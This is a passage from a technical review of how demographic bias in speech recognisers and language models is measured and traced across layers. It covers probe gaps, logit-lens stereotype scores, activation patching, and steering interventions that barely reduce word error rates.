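| 80% | 88.9% | 4.4 points |
| 98% | 99.0% | 0.5 points |

A disadvantage that stays the same across layers could produce the patterns in both speaker identification and recognition. The gap grows with depth in both tasks, because the error rate in speaker identification starts near the top of this table and rises, while the error rate in recognition starts near the bottom and falls. If the recognition error rate falls far enough, the gap levels off and then shrinks slightly, as it did in most of the models.

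This calculation is not in the paper, and it shows only that the explanation is possible. The researchers plot the error rates for each layer without listing them, but they could calculate the odds ratio at every layer from their data. If the ratio stayed level in recognition, the better layers would have larger gaps only because there is more room for them. If it rose, those layers would disadvantage some speakers by more than the extra room explains. In the example, a constant ratio of 1.7 would shrink the gap from 5 points to about 2.3 near the ceiling, but the actual gap there is only 1 point.

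*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) points out that when errors are rare, differences in error rate can give too much weight to negligible gaps, and ratios can make those gaps look enormous. For example, an increase from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the error rate but adds only one error per thousand words. The paper proposes dividing the gap by the error rate or by a fixed minimum, whichever is larger.

The absolute gap at the layers a recogniser relies on still matters to its users, whatever causes it, because ten more wrong words in every hundred are a real disadvantage. The small gaps in the early layers do not justify using those layers, because a narrow gap does not amount to fairness if performance is poor for everyone, as Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*.

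### Does the bias come from pretraining?

Herron and colleagues conclude that pretraining builds the bias into the models. The gaps are certainly present before any fine-tuning. But the French model complicates the explanation. If a model favoured native speakers of American English because it had heard more of them in pretraining, a model that had heard only French should not favour them. Yet it showed the same pattern for non-native speakers, as did the model trained on 53 languages. The mix of accents in the pretraining data is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. (This argument is weaker for age, because a French corpus may also contain few children.)

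Studies that varied the pretraining data also suggest that balancing it does not reliably reduce bias, at least for gender. *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) describes an experiment in which Boito and colleagues pretrained wav2vec 2.0 on different proportions of male and female speech. Balanced data did not necessarily reduce bias, and the outcome depended on how the model was used afterwards. *Don't speak too fast* (2021) found that effective pretraining does not require gender-balanced data. These results are weak evidence about the gaps for children and non-native speakers, however, because recognition on Sonos hardly differs between men and women.

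Some of the bias may come from the probe. The researchers argue that a linear probe is too simple to learn much bias of its own, so any gap must come from the encoder. But even a linear probe fits its training data, which probably comes mostly from native speakers. They contribute about 85% of the recordings in the Sonos test set, and Sekkat and colleagues designed the training set to have a similar mix. A probe trained on this data could favour native speakers whichever language the encoder had learned from.

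The gaps may also come from the recordings. Children's speech is more variable and less precisely articulated, so it may be harder to transcribe from any set of features. Herron and colleagues suggest something similar when they mention inherent challenges in modelling some groups. Probes on a plain spectrogram or on an encoder with random weights would help separate these explanations. If the gaps were already there, pretraining could not have created them, although it might have made them larger. The study reports no such baseline, so the first transformer layer is the earliest point at which the researchers measured a gap, but the gap may begin earlier.

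### What fine-tuning changes

The researchers fine-tuned the models for speech recognition on English recordings from Common Voice, then trained new probes on every layer. In a second version, they added the speaker classifiers described earlier, which strengthen speaker information at a middle layer and suppress it at a late one. Both versions reduced errors, particularly in the later layers, but left the mean absolute gaps almost unchanged.

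A group's relative disadvantage can grow even when the absolute gap stays the same. Suppose that fine-tuning lowers two groups' error rates from 40% and 30% to 25% and 15%. The mean absolute gap stays at 5 points, but the odds ratio rises from 1.6 to 1.9. Both error rates fall by 15 points, which removes half of the better-served group's errors but only three eighths of the other group's.

The result does not show that fine-tuning can never narrow gaps. Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, fine-tuned recognisers on conversations in 26 varieties of accented English. They measured the average error rate over accents and the difference between the best and worst accent:

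| Model and training | Average word error rate | Best-to-worst difference |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large, before fine-tuning | 58.3% | 114.0 points |
| Whisper-large, ordinary fine-tuning | 26.7% | 30.1 points |
| Whisper-large, with added fairness objectives | 24.1% | 30.8 points |
| SeamlessM4T-medium, before fine-tuning | 67.2% | 42.5 points |
| SeamlessM4T-medium, ordinary fine-tuning | 40.5% | 50.8 points |
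| SeamlessM4T-medium, with added fairness objectives | 29.0% | 29.0 points |

For Whisper, ordinary fine-tuning greatly narrowed the difference between accents, and the fairness objectives narrowed it no further. The initial difference of 114 points means that at least one accent had an error rate above 100%, so Whisper must have inserted many words. Fine-tuning may have stopped its decoder from doing this, and a linear probe on the encoder would not detect that change. SeamlessM4T, a translation and recognition model from Meta, had a smaller average error after ordinary fine-tuning but a larger difference between accents. We would expect this from the calculation above when error rates fall from a high level towards the middle of the range.

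The training data may also explain why the two studies disagree. Swain and colleagues fine-tuned on the kinds of accents they tested, whereas Herron's team used a general collection and tested on voice commands. ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues argue in *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn't a One-Size-Fits-All* that gaps between groups depend on the data and the task as well as the model. Lin and colleagues report that rebalancing the training data often narrows gaps by gender, age and accent. However, in *Balanced Fine-Tuning Is Not Enough*, models fine-tuned on balanced data to predict gender, ethnicity and economic class still had very uneven precision and recall across groups.

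### Shifted or scattered sounds?

A remedy is more likely to work if researchers know what kind of error affects the disadvantaged groups. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. In a systematic error, the model places a group's version of a sound in a different region from other speakers' versions, so a probe trained on those speakers draws the boundary in the wrong place for the group. In a random error, the group's vectors for the sound are in the right region but are more scattered, so more of them fall on the wrong side of any boundary.

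The researchers studied six encoders fine-tuned for speech recognition, using 951 speakers from the Sonos dataset. They combined the six regional American dialects into one group of native speakers, and all adults up to age 54 into one age group. For each speaker, they took 30 examples of each of the 25 most common phones and averaged the middle third of each example's frames, where neighbouring sounds interfere least.

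They first trained linear probes to identify the phones, using speakers from one group only or an equal number from each, with the total number of speakers held constant. Training only on children did not improve recognition for any group, including children. If systematic error were the main problem, it should have helped children, because the probe could have placed the boundary where their sounds require it. Training only on adults did help adults at most layers.

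There was some evidence of systematic error for dialect. At many layers, probes worked best for Asian, Latino and native speakers when trained on the speaker's own group. These gains were largest in the early layers, but they were small and not significant in every model. Training on African-American speakers did not improve results for that group. Training separately on men and women helped both groups in the early layers and less in the later ones.

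The choice of training speakers hardly changed which groups did best or worst, except in the first few layers, where it sometimes reversed the order of age and dialect groups. It is therefore unlikely to explain the gaps in the later layers of the layer-wise study, but it may well explain those in the first few.

The next table shows the results of probes trained on balanced data, at each model's best layer. The gap is the percentage difference between the best and worst groups.

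| Model | F1 for phones | Gender gap | Age gap | Dialect gap | Ethnicity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM-large | 0.91 | 0.64 | 2.74 | 4.48 | 2.43 |
| wav2vec 2.0, 53 languages | 0.90 | 0.21 | 3.02 | 6.23 | 2.34 |
| WavLM-base+ | 0.88 | 0.08 | 3.85 | 5.26 | 2.39 |
| Whisper-medium | 0.88 | 0.03 | 3.51 | 6.33 | 1.90 |
| wav2vec 2.0, English | 0.87 | 0.21 | 4.18 | 7.70 | 3.46 |
| DeCoAR 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 3.95 | 7.28 | 3.01 |

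The more accurate models tend to have smaller gaps for age and dialect, whereas the more accurate layers in the layer-wise study had larger ones. There are only six models, and differences between models may not resemble differences between layers. Still, when error rates are already low, a constant disadvantage would produce smaller gaps in more accurate models.

The researchers measured scatter directly by calculating the squared distance from each example of a phone to its three nearest neighbours among examples of the same phone by the same speaker. They avoided using the distance from the average because some phones form several tight clusters. An *r*, for instance, may sit in one of two places in the later layers, so its average would lie in the empty space between them.

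Children's phones were much more scattered than adults', and African-American speakers' phones were more scattered than Caucasian speakers'. Latino and Asian speakers had more scattered phones than native speakers by the final layers, though the middle layers varied. Scatter was similar for men and women. In every model, greater scatter went with lower accuracy. Herron and colleagues conclude that both kinds of error occur but that scatter is probably the greater obstacle to fairness.

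Adding the speaker classifiers during fine-tuning changed neither the scatter nor the benefit of training a probe on one group. The researchers suggest that the method could correct a shift by removing differences between speakers from the late layers, but that ordinary fine-tuning leaves little systematic error there to correct. The method also does not pull a speaker's scattered examples closer together, so they propose training objectives that do this directly, such as contrastive learning on phones.

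Some of the scatter may come from the software that located the phones in the recordings, rather than from the models. If the software is less precise for children or non-native speakers, their examples will contain more of the neighbouring sounds. The results for ethnicity are based on only 98 speakers.

The two tests could also miss errors that arise when each speaker in a group pronounces a sound consistently but differently from the others. This may happen in the "Asian" group in Sonos, which includes people from both South and East Asia. Training a probe on the whole group would then help little, and the distance between one speaker's examples would be small. A probe trained on a few recordings of the same person could detect this, because it should improve recognition much more for a speaker who is consistent but unusual than for one whose own examples are scattered.

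## How have stereotypes been traced through the layers?

Researchers measure stereotyped associations by comparing the probabilities a language model gives to two versions of a sentence, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. They use this comparison because error rates cannot measure such associations.

The StereoSet benchmark contains sentences with a gap and three candidate words to fill it. For *Girls tend to be more ___ than boys*, the candidates are *soft* (stereotyped), *determined* (anti-stereotyped) and *fish* (unrelated). The stereotype score is the share of sentences in which the model gives the stereotyped version a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one, so a model with no overall preference scores 50%. *BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 72% for gender, 65% for race and 61% for religion in Llama 3 8B.

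These benchmarks are imperfect. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) introduced sentence pairs as an alternative to StereoSet and had crowdworkers check examples from both. The crowdworkers confirmed 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples but only 62% of StereoSet's. Most of the results below use StereoSet, so they are more trustworthy as averages than for any single sentence.

### Scoring a stereotype at one layer

The stereotype score describes only the model's output. The logit lens, which applies the output step to an earlier hidden state, extends the comparison to every layer. *Layered Bias* (2023) did this for OPT, LLaMA and LLaMA 2, using StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Cassese, Puccetti and Esuli (2025), in *Prompt-based Bias Control in Large Language Models*, applied the lens to newer models. They asked each model to fill the gap with one word, then read off the probabilities of the three candidates at the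 position where the answer begins. If $p^\ell$ is the lens's probability at layer ℓ, the relative probability of the stereotyped word *S* is

$$r^\ell_S=\frac{p^\ell(S)}{p^\ell(S)+p^\ell(A)+p^\ell(U)},$$

where *A* is the anti-stereotyped and *U* the unrelated word. Here is the sentence about girls at three layers of a 32-layer model, with invented probabilities:

| Layer | *soft* | *determined* | *fish* | Relative probability of *soft* |
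|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002% | 0.002% | 0.002% | 33% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 32 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 60% |

At layer 4, the lens gives none of the three words a higher probability than the others. *Soft* is 1.5 times as probable as *determined* at layer 20 and twice as probable at layer 32. The difference between their probabilities grows thirtyfold between these two layers, mostly because both words become more probable. Using relative probability removes this general rise. All three words can still be unlikely answers, and in the models that Cassese and colleagues tested, none of them was among the most probable words.

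### What a request for fairness changes

Cassese and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that added the instruction "Ensure that the chosen word is non-offensive and free from stereotypes." The table shows their results for the sentences about race.

| Model | Layer | Stereotyped word, plain → fairness prompt | Anti-stereotyped word, plain → fairness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Second-to-last | 59.0% → 51.8% | 29.0% → 36.5% |
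| Llama 3.1 8B | Last | 63.2% → 52.7% | 26.0% → 36.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Second-to-last | 58.5% → 52.3% | 27.8% → 34.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Last | 59.8% → 53.5% | 27.7% → 35.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Second-to-last | 82.5% → 81.7% | 9.2% → 10.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Last | 62.5% → 51.4% | 32.7% → 42.2% |

The fairness prompt made the stereotyped word less dominant but did not reverse the order. In the lower half of each model, all three words stayed close to one third. The stereotyped word pulled ahead about halfway up each model, after layers 15–17 in the two 32-layer models and after layers 20–22 in the 42-layer Gemma.

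These figures are probably the share of sentences in which each word ranked first, although the paper describes them as average relative probabilities. Each figure is a multiple of 1/960, and the race set has 962 sentences. If so, with the plain prompt, the stereotyped word ranked first in 63% of sentences at Llama's last layer, but by an unknown margin.

The even split in the lower layers may only reflect the weakness of the logit lens in early layers. *Fairness Mediator* (2025) instead applied trained probes to the feed-forward steps of a 32-layer model. The probes also detected stereotyped associations better in the middle and deeper layers, but this shows only where the associations can be detected.

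Gemma's drop from 82.5% to 62.5% in a single layer could mean that the last block suppresses stereotyped words, or that the lens is inaccurate at the layer before it. The tuned lens might help distinguish these explanations, but Cassese and colleagues left it out because of how much computation it requires.

They also asked people to judge word lists the models had produced for 100 sentences. With the fairness prompt, the share of lists containing stereotypes fell from 36% to 14% for Gemma and from 33% to 24% for Llama, but stayed at 31% for OLMo. Yet OLMo's layers had shifted about as much as Llama's. This is weak evidence that a model can change internally without changing its answers, because the two experiments used different prompts and 100 sentences are too few to conclude much from a nine-point difference.

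### Gender in text encoders

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar probed text encoders for the gender of people in biographies. They reported description length as compression, the factor by which the probe's code is shorter than a uniform code. In all the encoders, compression fell through the early and middle layers, then rose to its highest value at the last layer.

They call a layer biased if gender is more compressible there than in the random baseline, but this shows only that the layer contains information about gender, not a stereotype. Biographies usually refer to their subject as *he* or *she*, and an encoder has to represent that information to capture the text's meaning.

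The study also examined debiasing. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) replaces gendered words in the training text to weaken the usual link between gender and, for example, occupation. Retraining BERT-large with CDA lowered the compression at its last layer from 23.08 to 11.98, while applying CDA only after ordinary pretraining lowered it to 20.34. In BERT-base, extra dropout after pretraining raised the compression from 23.47 to 24.63, although the model's CrowS-Pairs score moved slightly closer to the ideal of 50, from 58.0 to 57.3.

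Even the best of these results leaves gender very easy to read. A compression of 11.98 corresponds to 0.08 bits per biography, compared with 0.04 before debiasing and 1 bit for a random guess. But debiasing can succeed without removing gender, because a model could represent that a biography describes a woman and still not favour *nurse* over *surgeon*. The finding that outputs improve while gender stays readable is therefore less contradictory than Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest.

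Fine-tuning the encoders to predict one of 28 occupations reduced the compression of gender much more, often below the random baseline. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that much of the remaining bias in such systems may come from the classifier on top. However, the classifier's only input is the encoder's output, which may still contain details that correlate with gender, such as attendance at a women's college.

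### Swapping part of a computation

Neither the lens nor a probe can show which components cause a stereotyped prediction. Vig and colleagues (2020) addressed this in GPT-2 with causal mediation analysis, which treats a component, such as an attention head, as a possible link between a word in the sentence and the model's output. The method compares two versions of a sentence, for example *The interpreter said that* and *The man said that*, and measures an output *y*, here the probability of *she* divided by that of *he*:

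1. Run both sentences and record *y* and the component's activation in each. The relative change in *y* is the total effect.
2. Run the first sentence again, but replace the component's activation with the one from the second. The change in *y* is the indirect effect, which passes through this component.
3. Run the second sentence with the component held at its value from the first. The change from the first sentence's *y* is the direct effect, which bypasses the component.

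With *x* and *x′* for the two sentences and *z* for the component, the indirect effect is

$$\text{IE}=\frac{y\big(x;\,z\leftarrow z(x')\big)}{y(x)}-1.$$

Suppose *she* is twice as probable as *he* after the sentence about the interpreter, but only a tenth as probable after the one about the man. The total effect is 0.1/2 − 1, or −95%. If copying one head's activation lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.6, the indirect effect is −20%. The direct effect might still be −94%, because other components can carry much of the same information, so the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total.

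The choice of sentences determines what the result means. *Man* is male by definition, so a component that responds to this swap encodes gender but may not encode the stereotype that interpreters are women. Swapping *interpreter* for *architect* would be a more specific test, because neither version of the sentence would contain information about gender.

Researchers now usually call the second step activation patching. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) applied it to OLMo-7B-Instruct, which wrote short descriptions of patients with a given disease. The researchers copied a "male" activation pattern into the feed-forward step at layer 18, at the last token of *multiple sclerosis*. The pattern did not change the patient's gender at normal strength, but at twice that strength or more it made every patient male and left the rest of the description much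 the same. Layer 18 can therefore control the patient's gender, but the failure at normal strength suggests that the model does not ordinarily determine gender at that position alone.

Other work points to earlier layers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) patched 28 layers using 1,034 pairs of prompts that differed in gender-associated wording. It measured the effect by KL divergence, which grows as the patched and original output probabilities move apart. The average divergence was 6.4 to 6.6 in the first eight layers, 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. The paper concludes that the effect is concentrated in the early layers, but the average fell by less than a fifth between those layers and layer 22, so the effect is only weakly localised. KL divergence also counts any change in the output, including changes unrelated to stereotypes. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that attention differed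 most between stereotype-related pronoun pairings at layers 0 and 8, but it did not intervene on the model to make this comparison.

### Scrambling the group and restoring it

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, traced stereotypes in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Pythia models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They used StereoSet-style pairs such as *Italy is known for being full of lazy people* and the same sentence with *diligent*. Their measure of preference is the log-probability difference

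$$\text{LPD}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log P(x_i^{\text{stereo}})-\log P(x_i^{\text{anti}})\big],$$

where each log-probability is an average per token. A difference of 0.241, for example, would make the stereotyped version of a ten-token sentence about 11 times as probable as the other.

Instead of swapping one group for another, they add random noise to the embedding of the group's name, here *Italy*. They then repeat the noisy run but restore the original hidden state of one token at one layer. The normalised indirect effect is the share of the lost preference that this brings back:

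$$\text{NIE}=\frac{\text{LPD}_{\text{restored}}-\text{LPD}_{\text{noisy}}}{\text{LPD}_{\text{clean}}-\text{LPD}_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

The table gives results for two pretrained models. The last three columns show what is recovered by restoring, at the group's name, either the full hidden state after the first block or only the outputs of one kind of step in the first few blocks (three in OLMo 2, four in Qwen2.5).

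| Model | Stereotypes about | Preference | Lost through noise | Full state | Feed-forward only | Attention only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Gender | 0.241 | 0.096 | 70% | 14% | 8% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Race | 0.130 | 0.070 | 58% | 11% | 10% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Professions | 0.198 | 0.101 | 76% | 11% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gender | 0.250 | 0.115 | 77% | 75% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Race | 0.112 | 0.095 | 61% | 58% | 69% |
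| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Professions | 0.175 | 0.084 | 82% | 76% | 82% |

The noise column may be the most important. In OLMo 2, scrambling the group's name removed only 40% of the preference for gender stereotypes. Some of the remainder may come from other clues, such as *boys* in the sentence about girls, or from traces of the name that survive the noise. But a model may also prefer *soft* to *determined* because *soft* is more common. That preference would raise the stereotype score whichever group the sentence mentioned, and it could account for part of the lead that Cassese and colleagues found with the logit lens.

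The noise enters at the embedding of the group's name, so restoring that token after the first block repairs most of the damage in any model. The large effect there is therefore not evidence that the first block stores the stereotype. Restoring the token just before *lazy* at the last layer is also bound to have a large effect, because the model predicts *lazy* from there. The layers in between are more informative, as the influence of the group's name declines and that of the token before *lazy* grows.

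The difference between the models in the last two columns may also have more to do with the size of the vectors their early blocks add than with stereotypes. Restoring what a block adds leaves the noise in the running sum. If Qwen's early blocks add vectors that are large compared with the embedding and OLMo's add smaller ones, the restored vectors could outweigh the noise in Qwen but not in OLMo.

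Yahia and colleagues used the method mainly to study post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. For three types of stereotype, they compared three models before and after this stage. The preference changed by between −9% and +14%, and the layer curves never differed by more than 0.17 on the NIE scale. A hidden state copied from the pretrained model, at the group's name after the first block, restored the preference in the assistant about as well as the assistant's own state did. The same was true in the other direction, and the largest difference was 0.024.

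Post-training thus left these stereotypes largely in place, but it also barely changed the models' weights. The median cosine similarity between the weights before and after post-training was at least 0.987 in every model family. More extensive post-training, or larger models, might give a different result.

### Associations in speech encoders

A speech model can form a stereotype about the person speaking as well as about the people a sentence mentions. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models*, tested whether encoders place some groups' voices closer to pleasant-sounding speech. Their test, SpEAT, takes a recording *w* and compares its average cosine similarity to emotionally positive recordings *A* and negative ones *B*:

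$$s(w)=\underset{a\in A}{\text{mean}}\cos(w,a)-\underset{b\in B}{\text{mean}}\cos(w,b).$$

The effect size for two groups of speakers *X* and *Y* is

$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y)}{\text{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}.$$

Values above 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 count as small, medium and large. A positive value means the first group in the column heading is closer to positive speech.

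| Features | Young / old | American / Korean | Women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.21 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| HuBERT Base | 0.52 | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| Mel spectrogram | −0.32 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| MFCC, a compact summary of the spectrum | −0.05 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The encoders mostly show larger effects than the plain acoustic features, and the researchers conclude that pretraining amplifies social bias. But the test cannot distinguish a social association from a similarity in sound. If the positive recordings are higher in pitch, women's voices will be closer to them for that reason alone. An encoder whose features vary most with pitch, as WavLM's do, could therefore score higher than a spectrogram without learning anything about how people regard women.

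The effect size can also be large when the differences in similarity are tiny. If *s* averages 0.03 for women and 0.01 for men, with a standard deviation of 0.02, then *d* is 1.0.

Lin and colleagues combined the vectors from all layers before calculating *d*, so their SpEAT results don't show which layers contain the association. They found that encoders with three wide layers mostly had smaller effects than equally large encoders with twelve narrow layers. For gender in wav2vec 2.0, *d* was 0.07 with three layers and 0.85 with twelve. This compares whole models, so calculating *d* separately for each layer would be a more direct test.

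### What is said and how it sounds

In models that answer spoken questions, a biased answer can come from the words or from the voice. *VoiceBBQ* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2025) separates the two using an existing question-answering benchmark. An item might describe an older and a younger job applicant and ask which of them is bad with computers. Some versions of the description give the answer, while in others the right response is that nobody can tell. A speech synthesiser read each description in 16 voices, four each of American male, American female, British male and British female. The questions stayed in writing.

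To measure bias from content, the researchers averaged over the voices and compared each speech model with the text model inside it. Across eleven categories of bias, Qwen2-Audio's scores correlated with those of its text model at about 0.85, whether or not the questions gave enough information to answer. For LLaMA-Omni, the correlation was 0.62 on questions without enough information and 0.30 on questions with enough. LLaMA-Omni's further training on spoken instructions may have changed its biases.

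To measure bias from sound, the researchers kept the words the same and changed the voice. On questions that gave enough information to answer, switching between male and female voices changed LLaMA-Omni's bias score by 5.3 percentage points for socioeconomic status and 4.0 for gender identity. Qwen2-Audio's scores changed by 0.0 and 0.1 points, respectively.

Choi and colleagues attribute this contrast to the speech encoders. LLaMA-Omni uses a frozen Whisper encoder, which they think passes on the speaker's characteristics unchanged. But when they first described the models, they had expected the frozen encoder to limit the influence of the voice, and Qwen2-Audio's jointly trained encoder to let more of it through. VoiceBBQ records only answers, so its results can't show which account is right. Researchers could find out by patching, copying hidden states layer by layer between a male and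 a female reading of the same words. The two readings would need the same timing so that their frames match.

*Acoustic-Based Gender Differentiation in Speech-Aware Language Models* (Choi, Seol and colleagues, 2025) has the same difficulty. It found that six LLaMA-Omni models gave much the same answers to male and female voices. When the options were stereotypically male and female, five of the six significantly preferred the male one. The abstract attributes the pattern mainly to the Whisper encoder, but the discussion of the results suggests that the language model that follows the encoder may be responsible.

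Multiple-choice questions may also miss stereotypes that appear in free text. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) played recordings of real speakers to 12 models and asked open-ended questions, such as which hobbies the speaker might enjoy. DeSTA2.5-Audio more often suggested cooking and yoga to women, and hiking and martial arts to men. *VIBE* scored such differences from 0 (both groups get the same distribution of answers) to 100 (the distributions don't overlap).

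For gender, DeSTA2.5-Audio scored 46 on hobbies, so its suggestions to men and women overlapped by about 54%. The average over all models was 14 for hobbies and 2 for reviews of job candidates. Like VoiceBBQ, *VIBE* measures only the models' output. Anyone tracing these associations through the layers would have to choose the task carefully, because a model that looks heavily biased on one task can look almost neutral on another.

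## Can bias be followed to the output, and does changing a layer reduce it?

Changing a layer makes a speech recogniser fairer only if later layers carry the change forward and the recogniser then gets more words right. For example, if a probe can read an accent at layer 12 and the recogniser makes more errors for people with that accent, the hidden states there could be pushed towards those of speakers it transcribes more accurately. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (September 2026), Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis measured the effect of such changes on what probes could read, on the later layers and on the word error rate. They could shift the probe results almost at will, but the errors hardly changed.

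### Pushing one group towards another

The study probed all 25 layers of the encoders in Whisper-medium and the large versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. The recordings came from Common Voice and from the Speech Accent Archive, where everyone reads the same English passage. On Common Voice, the best macro F1 for sex or gender ranged from 0.924 in wav2vec 2.0 to 0.941 in Whisper, at layers 9 to 12. Accent scores ranged from 0.544 to 0.696, compared with 0.190 for random guessing.

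For each comparison, the researchers chose a source group *S* with a higher word error rate and a target group *T* with a lower one, such as teenagers and people in their forties. They computed the direction from source to target in two ways. The centroid direction is the difference between the group averages,

$$v_{\text{ctr}}^{\ell}=\bar h_T^{\ell}-\bar h_S^{\ell},$$

where $\bar h_T^{\ell}$ and $\bar h_S^{\ell}$ are the averages for the two groups at layer ℓ. Each recording enters them as the average of its frames. The probe direction comes from the weights of a linear probe that separates the two groups:

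$$v_{\text{probe}}^{\ell}=(w_T-w_S)\oslash\sigma .$$

The probe was trained on coordinates rescaled to have equal spread. Dividing each of its weights by that coordinate's standard deviation σ converts the direction back to the model's original scale.

The researchers then added the direction, scaled to length one and multiplied by a strength α, to every frame at one layer:

$$H^{\ell}\leftarrow H^{\ell}+\alpha\,\frac{v^{\ell}}{\lVert v^{\ell}\rVert}.$$

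They changed only the source group's recordings. To follow the change, they applied probes at the later layers and measured the target rate, the share of source recordings that a probe assigns to the target group.

### Large shifts, few corrected words

After exploratory sweeps over models, groups, layers and strengths, Bourrel and colleagues reran 22 settings. Most had looked promising, and some served as contrasts. In 18 of them the error rate fell, and in nine the 95% interval lay wholly below zero, but no reduction reached even 0.7 percentage points. These four reruns show how loosely the two measurements are connected:

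| Model and groups | Direction | Target rate just after the change | Word error rate before | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, male → female | Probe | 5.52% → 99.87% | 12.806% | −0.237 |
| HuBERT, teens → forties | Centroid | 17.87% → 98.48% | 27.618% | −0.440 |
| HuBERT, Spanish → English | Centroid | 2.78% → 47.22% | 11.957% | −0.684 |
| wav2vec 2.0, male → female | Probe | 8.09% → 99.87% | 36.760% | +0.118 |

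The largest gain in the study, for native speakers of Spanish, narrows an 8.662-point gap by 0.684 points and is based on 36 recordings. The archive's passage has 69 words, so the error rates correspond to 297 errors in 2,484 words before the change and 280 after it.

In the last row, the probe classified all but one of 779 men's recordings as women's, and the error rate rose. This is weak evidence that the shift harms recognition, because the error rate fell in about 14% of the bootstrap resamples. It is still good evidence that an almost complete shift in the probe's output need not improve recognition.

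Choosing settings after a sweep favours those that did well by luck, so nine successes out of 22 is not an estimate of how often the method works. The intervals do not correct for this search. Because the selection should have made the method look better than it is, the small gains are stronger evidence that its effect is small.

Probe scores were also an unreliable guide to where to intervene. For gender in Whisper, the rank correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and its best gain from the centroid direction was 0.004. The probe did best at layer 9 and the intervention at layer 23. But for age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for the probe and 12 for the intervention.

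### Why the words may not follow the probe

In the wav2vec 2.0 case, the shift from the change at layer 4 faded by the last layer, where the target rate was 40.56% with the change and 39.67% without it. Text models can behave similarly. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that a vector added to an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B shrank roughly exponentially over the following layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found one possible mechanism. In five of seven families of text models, each layer's addition tended to oppose part of the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's addition, the next layer's correction changed with it. Speech encoders may or may not do the same.

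In Whisper, the target rate at the last encoder layer was still 96.53%, compared with 5.13% without the change, yet the error rate fell by only 0.237 points. Fading therefore cannot explain the small improvement. The shift reached the decoder but seems to have had little to do with the errors. This is plausible if speaker and phone information lie in largely separate directions, as Liu and colleagues found in other speech models. A vector could then reverse the apparent gender of a voice without moving a vowel closer to the right phone.

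A constant vector also cannot correct differences that vary from sound to sound. A Scottish *r* may need to move in one direction and a Scottish vowel in another. Nor can it make scattered sounds more compact, because moving two examples by the same vector leaves the distance between them unchanged:

$$\lVert (h_i+v)-(h_j+v)\rVert=\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert .$$

Herron and colleagues found that scatter was probably a greater obstacle than displacement for the groups that recognisers serve worst, including children. If that also holds for teenagers, pushing their hidden states towards those of people in their forties would shift them all without reducing their scatter.

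The change may also damage information needed for speech recognition. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that interventions often push hidden states outside their natural range, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not. The wav2vec 2.0 case shows signs of this. No layer's gender probe scored above 0.924, so the probe should misclassify roughly 7% of real women's recordings. It classified all but one of the altered men's recordings as female, a higher share than expected for real women's recordings. One transcript in this rerun changed from the correct "Berlin work became practically" to "Berlinwork became practicalaly". In another rerun, the intervention corrected "pad style" to the place name "Padstow".

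The directions may be inaccurate because the researchers averaged over padding as well as speech. They extended short recordings to 30 seconds, so the average for a five-second clip includes five times as much padding as speech. If one group's recordings are longer, the difference between the group averages partly reflects the amount of padding. This could happen if non-native speakers read the passage more slowly. Averaging also discards the timing of the sounds that mark an accent.

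The method would be hard to use in practice even if the gain were larger, because it needs a label for the speaker's group before transcription, and recognisers normally don't have one. Asking speakers for this information or inferring it from their voices would create privacy risks, and a wrong guess would apply the change to the speech of someone outside the intended group. Bourrel and colleagues did not fully analyse how the vectors affect other groups. They also warn against treating the speech of the better-served group as the standard that others should match.

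### Does one weak intervention show that tracing fails?

The study tested one simple kind of change, so it is weak evidence about whether researchers could trace a group gap by other means. Researchers have traced other errors in speech models. *Beyond Transcription* examined recordings for which Whisper repeats itself, for instance by turning ten spoken repetitions of "hey" into hundreds. The researchers replaced the output of single components with activations from a clean recording. Doing this to the decoder's attention to the audio stopped the repetition in 76% of 102 cases at layer 23, and in another 13% at layer 18. Replacing the output of the decoder's self-attention or feed-forward steps had no measurable effect.

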